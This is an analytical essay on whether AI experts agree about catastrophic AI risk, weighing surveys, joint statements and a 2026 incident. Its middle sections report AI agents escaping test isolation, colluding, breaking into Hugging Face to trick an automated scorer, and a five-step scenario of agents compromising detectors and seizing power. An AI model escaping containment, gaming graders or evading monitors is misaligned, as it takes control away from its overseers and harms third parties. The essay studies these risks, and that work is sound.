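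Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has given several figures for the risk from AI. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) reports his estimate as 10–20% within three decades. In September 2026 he said that 10% within a decade was not unreasonable, but added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superhuman AI with present methods would kill everyone, say on their book's website that Hinton's "independent personal assessment" is above 50% (*But experts don't all agree about the risks!*). If his lower figures already take into account the views of less worried colleagues, an outsider who combines them with those colleagues' estimates counts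 some opinions twice.

Agreement between estimates can mislead in the same way. Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question and found that their estimate of the risk was also about 10%. But the models had probably learned from published polls of experts, as Kauk warns, so their estimate is not independent evidence.

### What people who signed joint statements endorsed

Joint statements avoid this confusion by leaving out the numbers. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* (2023) says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, more than 300 AI scientists signed it. The Center says it kept the statement short because people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks.

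The statement is good evidence that its signatories think extinction deserves serious attention, but it doesn't define a global priority or specify how much money or freedom to give up for one. A researcher could sign it whether they thought the risk was 1% or 90%. The comparison with nuclear war doesn't imply that extinction is likely, since governments rightly try to prevent nuclear war even when few people expect it.

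The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, asks for much more. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. This puts the burden of proof on the developers. Signatories can still disagree about how dangerous superintelligence would be. The statement also doesn't specify how broad the consensus must be or which scientists would count.

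More than 1,250 AI researchers signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* says that they begged the US government to slow AI development, but the passages it quotes say only that society "may need the option to buy time" and that the world lacks the tools to pace progress deliberately. Someone who opposed any slowdown in 2026 could agree with both claims, since they might want the option to be available later.

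The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition appeared in 2026, is a review of evidence. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, explains that 96 experts wrote the first edition mainly to compile evidence, and partly to identify any existing consensus. Outsiders shouldn't count contributors as endorsing a probability of catastrophe, because helping to write such a review doesn't commit them to one.

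### Two pictures of future AI

Social calibration, Miller's first condition, requires shared standards and a shared view of what exists. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested something close to this by asking AI experts what they believed and which concepts they knew. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, and 111 replied.

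Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. A person can consistently hold both views. Someone who puts the risk at 2% may think it deserves study and that colleagues who say 50% are exaggerating.

Field found two outlooks. People with the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to believe that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that the risks are overstated. People with the second see future AI as an uncontrollable agent, more like a new species than a piece of software, and expect advanced systems to spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control. The two groups disagree about what kind of thing an advanced AI would be, and Miller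 says a shared view of this is part of what a consensus requires.

However, the survey doesn't show that the field consists of two camps. Field's diagram links two beliefs if their correlation is at least 0.25, and at that level one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The contrast between professions is also uncertain. Safety researchers' average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics. But the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so they may come from as few as seven people.

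The respondents shared much more knowledge about present systems. All of them knew at least a little about machine learning algorithms, but 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had heard of it but knew nothing about it. The term refers to the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of the term, which doesn't fit the detailed results.) The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such concepts. Field takes this as a reason to explain the concepts better, but the lack of concern could instead be the cause, since people who find a subject unconvincing rarely read much about it.

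Researchers also seem to lack a shared understanding of the systems that would create the danger. In the AI Impacts survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2098. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the dates should be close together, but they are 56 years apart. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

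Stating a definition doesn't fully solve the problem. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a small poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026. The pollsters defined artificial general intelligence as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said it already existed, while 52% said reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

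### What would change their minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out what would change the minds of 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk from AI. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* explains that the 11 concerned participants were all experts on AI or related risks, while the 11 sceptics were two such experts and nine "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events. The concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

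The participants worked together to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. Neither group moved much towards the other. The Institute expected one of the best questions they found to close the gap by only about 5%, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty. So after weeks of work, the participants had found hardly any early observation that both sides would treat as decisive.

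A difference in starting points could have the same effect even if both groups read evidence the same way. Suppose they agree that some discovery is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The sceptics should then move from 0.12% to 1.2%, and the concerned group from 20% to 71%. They would end up much further apart in percentage points despite applying the same standard to the evidence.

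There is no agreed way to choose the starting point. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters can estimate a risk from the frequency of similar events or from a well-tested theory, and that neither is available for extinction caused by AI. Someone who compares advanced AI with earlier technologies will start with a very low figure, while someone who compares it with the arrival of a more capable species will start with a high one. Field's two outlooks roughly match these comparisons.

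The groups were much closer when the Institute asked about a wider range of harms over the next thousand years. The median probability that AI would cause a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned group. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon serious harm might come and how bad it would be. The study chose people for their disagreement, so it can't show how divided the whole field is. Both groups have also seen several years of new evidence since then.

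There is also a dispute about the burden of proof. A writer on the blog Planned Obsolescence who is very worried about AI accepts that arguments about superintelligence are speculative and that science is right to demand more. The writer adds that these cautious norms could get us killed, because AI is changing faster than scientists can study it. A sceptic could agree about the evidence and still say that the worried side hasn't yet proved its case. The two would then disagree about what to do before there is proof.

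AI researchers therefore meet the calibration condition only for a modest claim, that the possibility of catastrophe deserves serious study. They may mean different things by "serious", as the Cairo delegates did by "family planning", but the claim still rules out ignoring the subject. They don't meet it for any particular probability of catastrophe. Even if everyone in a survey answered 10%, that would not be a consensus unless they had the same outcome, deadline and conditions in mind.

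### What the missing consensus means

Miller holds that we can't credit a community with knowing the answer to a question on which it genuinely disagrees. Some AI researchers may still know how great the danger is, but an outsider can't learn it from the field's collective opinion. Outsiders therefore can't infer that the field knows catastrophe is likely, or that it knows catastrophe is unlikely, even though most respondents to the AI Impacts survey put the probability below 25%.

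Yudkowsky and Soares take the lack of consensus as a sign that the field is immature, because experts in a mature technical field don't disagree this much about how their machines work. Immaturity usually suggests safety, since physicists who were still arguing about the nature of matter could not have built an atomic bomb. But AI companies "grow" their systems by training them and can make them more capable without understanding them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to physicists setting off larger and larger explosions while still debating the basic principles.

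They are right that disagreement gives little comfort when the machines are improving anyway. But we should expect an immature field to disagree whether or not its products are deadly, so the disagreement is very weak evidence either way. It also counts against any confident prediction, including theirs that everyone will die. They acknowledge that the disagreement doesn't prove their thesis, and advise readers to judge the arguments for themselves. But outsiders look for a consensus because few of them can judge the arguments.

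Sceptics, by contrast, see this disagreement as a reason to distrust the estimates. Hanania argues that their spread shows the field "can't agree on anything", so non-experts can't rely on it as they could on a consensus. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. Others reject the danger itself, including three of the five experts whom The Conversation asked whether AI poses an existential risk.

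Sceptics have a strong case against the numbers, because nobody can check a forecaster's record on human extinction. But an estimate of 10% can be unreliable without the risk being zero. A government that declines to act because the figures are uncertain is still assuming that the risk is small enough to accept. The sceptics' better point is that a costly policy needs more justification than the median answer to a survey.

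Bommasani thinks that AI researchers can build a consensus but lack an institution for doing so. The paper defines scientific consensus as general agreement among experts that accumulates with rigorous evidence, and finds no established process for forming one on AI policy. It proposes that NeurIPS run pilot projects based on the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Authors would discuss their disagreements instead of voting, express uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical ranges, and publish dissenting comments. The United Nations has since set up a scientific panel on AI, also modeled on the climate panel.

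Such a process would help most with definitions, because authors who have to put a number on a risk must first agree on which outcome they mean and by when. It couldn't supply missing evidence, and a panel under pressure to agree might hide its differences, as the geneticists did in 1956. NeurIPS also depends heavily on funding from the AI industry, which has an interest in the answers. Bommasani acknowledges this difficulty but thinks it is manageable.

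The Planned Obsolescence post is also hopeful, partly because some old disputes have been settled. Researchers used to argue about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet and let them run without supervision, and companies have now done all three. According to the post, the evidence on AI will probably never be as robust as the evidence on smoking or climate change, but researchers could agree on enough to justify serious technical standards. Agreement is most likely on narrower questions, such as whether a particular system resists being shut down in a test, where people with either of Field's outlooks could agree in advance on what would count as a yes.

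## Evidence and social diversity behind present opinion on AI catastrophe

Miller's other two conditions are that an opinion rests on varied evidence and that the people who hold it are socially diverse. An outsider can therefore apply them separately to people who are worried about AI catastrophe and people who aren't, even though AI researchers as a whole agree only that the subject deserves serious study.

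### What each side cites

Both sides use the same six kinds of evidence, most of which bears on a premise and not on catastrophe itself.

| Kind of evidence | What worried people cite | What unworried people cite | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical argument | AIs with almost any goal would seek power | Superintelligence, as people usually describe it, makes no sense | Catastrophe itself |
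| Experiments on model behaviour | Models learn to cheat during training and tests | Test conditions are artificial | Whether AIs will break rules |
| Incidents | Agents have broken into real companies' systems | The harm was small and people stopped it | Whether AIs will break rules and whether developers can contain them |
| Capability trends | AI's abilities are improving fast | Test scores exaggerate useful ability | How powerful AI will become |
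| Historical analogy | More capable species have displaced less capable ones | Electricity took decades to change industry | Whether people will have time to adapt |
| Economic reasoning | Competition leads developers to neglect safety | Businesses adopt new technology slowly | How carefully and how fast people will put AI to use |

Only the theoretical arguments extend to catastrophe itself, and they are the hardest to test. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed articles on existential risk from AI and found bold claims that often lacked support, including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points. Some authors assumed that AI would become conscious or aware of its own mortality. The argument for catastrophe doesn't require this assumption, since an AI could seek power as a means to some other goal without being conscious. The review covers only English-language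 articles listed in two databases in September 2024, so it misses much of the debate, which takes place in blogs and books.

The best-known case on the unworried side is Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. Electricity was also slow to change factories, which gained little from it for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust test scores as a guide to AI's effects. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but that is weak evidence that it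 could practise law.

These arguments from history and economics are less independent than they look, because both assume that AI will spread as earlier technologies did, through people who decide to use it. If an AI could do serious damage on its own initiative before its developer had released it, slow adoption would offer little protection. Both arguments would then fail for the same reason, as when different microscopes all showed biologists the same artefact.

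The worried side has a similar problem. Its experiments, incidents and capability trends all come from a few companies that train their models in similar ways. Predicting catastrophe from this evidence requires assuming that future systems will behave like present ones while becoming far more capable. The economic argument about competition is more independent. Rogoff argues in *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine* that the race between the United States and China is pushing safety aside, and his argument doesn't depend on a theory of what AIs want.

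### What the breach of Hugging Face shows

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. Agents are AI systems that carry out a series of actions with little supervision. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents off the internet, but they got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack, acknowledging in their written reasoning that it went beyond their assigned tasks. Their main aim was to learn how an automated scorer would judge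 their work, so that they could trick it.

This is strong evidence that capable agents sometimes act outside their authority, and that large numbers of them can do so together without instructions from anyone. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, so the evidence doesn't rest on OpenAI's word alone. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have said their models also hacked real systems during testing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

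The reports about the agents' motives are less independent. OpenAI supplied the records, chose the dates and could remove non-public information, although METR says the report notes any important removals. OpenAI also drew on METR's findings for its own account. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that this model was responsible for about 5% of the activity in the attack.

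Official inquiries could provide evidence beyond what OpenAI has selected. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists investigations by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. It warns that investigators who think of the agents as "rogue" may overlook the managers who decided how to run the tests.

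The breach reveals much less about catastrophe. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that OpenAI was running the tests with reduced safeguards, and the company's technical report claims that the protections on its public products would have detected the activity. Greenblatt writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were still trying to pass their tests, and OpenAI was able to stop them. METR's investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

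The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* suggests that there would be better support for a stronger claim if agents acted on goals of their own, fought back when people tried to stop them, or got past safeguards again and again. The July agents partly fit the last description. OpenAI rebuilt part of its infrastructure early that month, and the agents soon found new ways to communicate and reach the internet. But the staff who rebuilt it didn't yet understand what the agents had been doing, so the rebuild was not a serious attempt to contain them.

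### From the breach to a takeover

One of the METR investigators draws a much more alarming conclusion. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes in a personal capacity that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She describes a possible route with roughly five steps:

1. Agents establish a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company.
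2. They compromise the systems meant to detect them.
3. They recruit newer, more capable models.
4. The company hands over more and more of its work, until the agents control it.
5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on the agents, which then seize power.

The breach bears mainly on the first two steps. Suppose it raises someone's probability for the first step from 50% to 90%. If she gives each later step an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, her probability of a takeover by this route rises from 20% to 37%. With a 20% chance for each later step, it rises from 0.08% to 0.14%. The probability nearly doubles in both cases, but it depends far more on steps that nobody has observed.

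Other writers have skipped these steps. An opinion piece in Fortune (March 2026) cited three incidents: an agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code, another deleted a Meta researcher's emails despite her orders to stop, and a third diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The piece concluded that the debate over AIs turning against humans could "be laid to rest", but the incidents show only that agents sometimes do things people don't want them to do.

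### The sceptical reading

Many security specialists blame the breach on negligence. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says basic engineering practices could have prevented it. She thinks talk of autonomous machines helps OpenAI avoid responsibility and makes its products look powerful.

Narayanan and Kapoor take a middle position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They treat the incidents primarily as a security problem and say that known methods would have prevented the breach, but they think controlling more capable agents will take new research. They also see the incidents as support for their view that AI's dangers will emerge gradually, since the misbehaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing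 serious harm.

One weakness of this last argument is that people can learn only from the incidents they discover, and clumsy agents are the easiest to catch. Cotra fears that future agents will hide better, so there may never be another warning as clear as this one. Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* is more hopeful and compares the breach to the Morris worm of 1988. The worm, a student's faulty program, disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet, and the shock led institutions to prepare for deliberate attacks. The comparison is reassuring only if people can also recover from the next accident.

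According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) as a failure of security. The company reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved, and found that attempts to probe systems beyond the assigned task had become more common and that training had reinforced them. The breach required both agents inclined to break the rules and barriers they could get through, so better barriers would have prevented it without removing the inclination.

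Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test AI, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at tasks such as hacking. These concessions matter because their 2025 essay held that the risks come mainly from putting AI to use. The concessions also carry more weight than they would from someone who was worried all along.

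### Who agrees

Field surveyed people in several professions, which gives an outsider some evidence about who holds these opinions. The published percentages match 57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others, so perhaps only 86 of the 111 respondents gave their profession. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the same fellowship in Cambridge.

All three main groups tended to agree that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. On a five-point scale, the average was 4.7 for safety researchers, 4.0 for academics and 3.7 for people in industry. The groups disagreed about whether people overstate these risks, with people in industry (3.6) siding with the academics against the safety researchers. The samples are small, but they suggest that the modest claim that researchers should be concerned has support across different kinds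 of employer, and that stronger claims don't.

The range of disciplines is narrower. AI Impacts surveys people who publish at AI conferences, and they may know little about how wars spread or how societies recover from disasters. The academic literature doesn't make up for this, since Bareis and colleagues found few articles that considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is more varied, but its members answer a different question.

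National diversity is greater, at least among the people who advise governments. Bommasani notes that 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominated an advisory panel for the first International AI Safety Report. Signatories of the Center for AI Safety's statement include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as professors in Beijing. Nationality can affect opinions about AI. In AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, researchers from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in about 30 years, while those from North America expected it to take about 74.

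Women are a small minority of the authors at leading AI conferences, so surveys of these authors mostly record men's opinions. The effect on estimates of catastrophe is hard to predict. A report can still have a more balanced group of authors. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, considers gender, country, institution and discipline when it chooses authors.

### Which interests could explain each view

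Warnings about powerful AI can help the companies that build it. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist, argues in an interview with The Indian Express that if only the builders can understand a technology, only they can credibly define its risks. She sees the same problem in the tobacco and pharmaceutical industries. The newspaper also reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all called for slower development. Agreement among these rivals is less impressive than it looks, because a slowdown that applied to everyone would hurt each company less than pausing alone and might protect them all from newer competitors.

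Safety researchers' jobs depend partly on other people taking the danger seriously, and many chose the work because they were already worried. Bareis and colleagues cite critics who trace the concern to related movements, including effective altruism and longtermism. Such shared ideas could explain why people with different employers and nationalities agree.

METR needs companies to let its investigators in, and it admits that concern about discouraging them influenced some decisions about its report. It also accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for the investigation, but no payment. These pressures would tend to make its findings milder, so they are not a good reason to dismiss its evidence that agents broke the rules.

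People who aren't worried about AI catastrophe have interests too. Researchers who build AI for a living have a reason not to believe their work could kill everyone, and companies that sell AI may want to avoid regulation. After the breach, the chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to develop open security tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort. *AI is not normal technology* suggests Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That could explain why people share the essay, but it doesn't show its argument is wrong.

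Commercial interest can't explain scepticism as a whole. Khlaaf rejects the idea of rogue AI because she wants OpenAI to take responsibility, which an industry lobbyist would be unlikely to want. Commercial interest also doesn't explain the worries of academics who have no ties to AI companies.

The people who think that the danger deserves serious study don't all share a financial or national interest. They include company staff, academics and scientists in rival countries, and even Narayanan and Kapoor call for urgent investment in controlling agents. But many of these people have read the same arguments, so their agreement may still come from a shared intellectual source. Those who think that catastrophe is likely seem to be a much less varied group, so their agreement does less to rule out a shared interest or a shared intellectual source.

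### A discount for the safety researchers

The formula for effective numbers gives a rough idea of how much a shared background could matter. Suppose, for illustration, that each of Field's eight safety researchers estimates the probability of catastrophe with a typical error of 20 percentage points, and that their errors have a correlation of 0.5 because most attended the same fellowship.

The eight researchers' estimates would then be only as informative as 1.8 independent ones. Their average would typically be off by 15 points, compared with 7 if the estimates were independent. Adding a hundred more people from the same fellowship would reduce that error only to about 14 points.

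Consulting people from another field would help more. If economists replaced four of the eight safety researchers, and the economists' errors had a correlation of 0.5 with one another but only 0.1 with those of the remaining safety researchers, the new group would be worth about 2.8 independent people, with a typical error of 12 points. This assumes that each economist's estimate is as accurate as a safety researcher's, which may not be true on technical questions.

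The real correlations are unknown, and the same discount applies to sceptics who have taken their arguments from a single essay.

### How the three claims score

| Claim | Shared standards | Varied evidence | Social diversity | Weight of the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe deserves serious study | Fairly strong | Fairly strong | Fairly strong | Moderate |
| AI catastrophe has a particular probability, such as 10% | Weak | Weak | Partial | Very little |
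| AI catastrophe is likely | Weak | Partial for the premises, weak for the conclusion | Weak | None, since most researchers don't accept the claim |

The claim that AI catastrophe deserves serious study has the strongest evidence, partly because it requires the least. It requires only that catastrophe be a real possibility, so evidence for the premises supports it even if later steps in the argument remain uncertain. The breach, OpenAI's training records and the economics of competition all provide such evidence, and the economic argument would still hold if the company's records turned out to be misleading.

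Justifying a particular probability takes more, because someone has to estimate how likely each step is and how the steps combine. None of the six kinds of evidence favours 10% over 3% or 30%. To support the claim that catastrophe is likely, one must also show that every step of some route to it is probable, or that there are enough different routes to make up for the doubtful steps.

The opposite claim, that catastrophe is too improbable to matter, is no better supported. Its supporters are politically varied and include both critics of the AI industry and people who want less regulation. But their evidence mostly concerns how fast AI will spread through the economy, and AI can do harm before it spreads. The July agents did their damage before OpenAI had released the main model involved.

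## Applying the criteria for harmful dissent to disputes over AI risk

A person can dissent only from something that other people accept. AI researchers have no consensus on the probability of catastrophe, so someone who puts it at zero or at 99% is taking an extreme position but not dissenting.

The claim about AI risk that is closest to settled is that the risk deserves serious study. But nearly a quarter of the experts in Field's survey did not agree that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which is more than the marginal dissent that Miller allows. Someone who denies that the risk deserves study therefore belongs to a sizeable minority, unlike someone who denies that HIV causes AIDS.

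Biddle and Leuschner define dissent more loosely, as objecting to a conclusion, especially a widely held one, so an outsider can apply their four conditions for harmful dissent to AI risk even without a consensus. She should expect the conditions to be less useful there, because bad dissent does much of its harm by making settled questions look open, and AI risk isn't a settled question.

### Two extreme claims

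Yann LeCun is probably the best-known scientist who denies the danger. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and was Meta's chief AI scientist before founding his own company, AMI Labs. In an October 2026 interview, he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also said rogue AI agents came from leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test AI. Later that month he told reporters in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction and that, with proper safety standards, developing AI was safer than building a jet (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

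At the other extreme, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, according to Field.

Both men have explained their reasoning on Lex Fridman's podcast. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break the guests' arguments into premises. LeCun argues that people's own AI assistants will block manipulative AIs as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He adds that countermeasures have always followed new technologies, and that advances spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage.

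The comparison with spam works only if people can recover from the attacks that get through. Suppose defences stop 99.9% of attacks, and 1,000 attackers each attempt one that would do irreversible damage if it succeeded. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. LeCun could reply that no single attack could do such damage, but that is the point in dispute.

Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligent AI to a perpetual motion machine. Such control would require extremely complex software that ran for a century or more without a single bug, which nobody has ever written. This shows at most that nobody can guarantee safety, not that disaster is 99% likely. If AI had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the risk over a century would be 9.5%, and it would take about 4,600 years to reach 99%. To reach 99% within a century, the yearly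 risk would have to be 4.5%, and the fact that all software has bugs doesn't establish that figure.

### The four conditions

LeCun rejects the hypothesis that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Yampolskiy rejects the hypothesis that people can keep advanced AI under control.

| Condition | LeCun's denial | Yampolskiy's near-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would have severe consequences | Met | Partly met |
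| The research violates established standards | No agreed standard to judge by | No agreed standard to judge by |
| The research avoids risks to producers at the public's expense | Partly met | Not met |
| Risks to producers and to the public fall on different parties | Partly met | Partly met |

If governments follow LeCun and he is wrong, everyone could die. Wrongly banning advanced AI on Yampolskiy's advice would deprive people of its benefits, which could be a severe loss, but governments could later lift the ban. The condition about consequences is easy to meet because it ignores how probable the hypothesis is, so even someone who dismisses a prophecy that the world is about to end meets it.

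The condition about standards is much harder to apply. Toxicologists studying bisphenol A had a written rule for choosing test animals, from a panel that the US National Toxicology Program had convened. Nobody has an equivalent rule for judging whether a future technology will kill everyone. Bareis and colleagues argue that such scenarios can't be proved or disproved, only judged more or less plausible. They direct this argument at people who warn of catastrophe, but it applies equally to LeCun's confidence that there won't be one.

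The podcast study suggests why the field may be slow to develop such standards. Koçak and colleagues compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. Factual claims made up 39% of the premises, but only 19% of the underlying disagreements were about present facts. About two-thirds were about forecasts or causation. Conventions on test animals and statistical thresholds help researchers establish facts, but they don't help them determine whether a future AI could outwit its makers. The study covered only one podcast's guests and relied on language models to classify the disagreements. Still, the Forecasting Research Institute's months-long exercise also found that opposing experts disagreed mainly about what would happen.

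LeCun and Yampolskiy were also giving interviews, not publishing research, so there is no method to inspect, but ordinary standards of argument still apply. LeCun blames leaky sandboxes for the rogue agents, whereas OpenAI concluded that its training was as much at fault as its security. Yampolskiy's 99% estimate, as Field reports it, has no time frame. Both weaknesses are common in interviews, and neither is comparable to testing a chemical on rats that barely respond to it.

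LeCun's conclusion would spare AI companies costly restrictions, and he runs such a company. That satisfies only part of the condition about producers, which concerns research choices that make one kind of error more likely. Acting on Yampolskiy's claim would instead protect the public at great cost to producers. The same is true of most warnings about technology, so even a very poor warning will rarely meet Biddle and Leuschner's conditions.

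Miller's requirement that evidential thresholds be workable applies more evenly to the two sides. If Yampolskiy would call an AI safe only with a permanent guarantee against bugs, no test could satisfy him. Someone who would accept the danger only after a catastrophe has an equally useless standard. LeCun's comparison with jets suggests a better one, because regulators approve aircraft on the basis of tests and accident records without demanding perfection. But they have those records only because people survived to investigate the crashes, and an AI catastrophe might leave no one to investigate it.

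### Who pays for each mistake

If governments wrongly dismiss the danger, developers can keep selling their products without restrictions. The maker of a harmful chemical might profit while other people fell ill, but extinction would kill AI developers too, so the condition that risks fall on different parties is only partly met. But self-preservation is a weak safeguard, because an executive might accept a 1% chance of dying in return for enormous wealth and fame. This would impose the same risk on eight billion people, hardly any of whom would share his reward, and cause 80 million deaths in expectation.

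The public can also be harmed by a false alarm. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by a year would hold up medicines that would have saved 600,000 lives. The delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the probability of extinction by more than about one in 13,000. Nobody knows whether it would, and it could even raise the risk by letting a less careful developer take the lead. But the case for caution doesn't depend on a figure as high as Yampolskiy's, and anyone who rejects it because the danger is small would have to think the danger is very small.

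False alarms also do other kinds of harm. Field warns that "undue alarmism" could lead to missed opportunities. According to TVN24's *„Nie zniszczy świata ani rynku pracy". Ekspert uspokaja*, LeCun says a small share of high school students are depressed because they have read that AI will wipe out humanity. Bareis and colleagues think speculation about extinction is making it harder to regulate the harm AI does now.

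### Do warnings serve the developers?

Some critics say that AI companies benefit from warnings about AI risk. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts these companies with the cigarette executives who met at New York's Plaza Hotel in 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. In Kayser-Bril's account, AI companies instead protect themselves by flooding the debate with possible future risks. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender calls the companies' warnings part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power". LeCun agrees with these critics and says chief executives have an interest in stressing how powerful their products are.

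Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence for one version of this charge, that talk of extinction has increased investment in AI. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted the money and caused the worry. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so readers have a reason to check the argument. The argument about investment seems sound, but companies could still benefit in other ways, such as by gaining influence over regulation.

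A company's lobbying is better evidence of its interests than its public statements. The California bill SB 1047 would have required safety tests for the most powerful models and made developers legally liable. The Center for AI Safety helped draft it, as Bareis and colleagues note, so people who warn of catastrophe also try to influence legislation. Meta, which then employed LeCun, opposed the bill. OpenAI also opposed it, although its chief executive had signed the Center's statement on extinction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. OpenAI's behaviour partly fits Kayser-Bril's charge, since the company warned of a danger and then resisted a law about it. But its resistance also suggests that warnings stop being useful to developers once someone tries to turn them into binding rules.

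### The language of denial

Field compares the two kinds of scepticism, writing that doubts about climate science delayed policy and that doubts about AI safety "could be catastrophic". Field takes the term "AI risk skepticism" from a paper by Yampolskiy, who is on the opposite side of the dispute from the sceptics.

In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, Bregman accuses the left of denying AI the way the right denied climate change. He names Bender, Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. He says climate deniers first claimed that the planet wasn't warming, then that people weren't the cause, then that warming wouldn't be so bad. He thinks critics of AI have retreated in the same way, first calling it a parrot, then saying no serious business uses it, then calling it a financial bubble.

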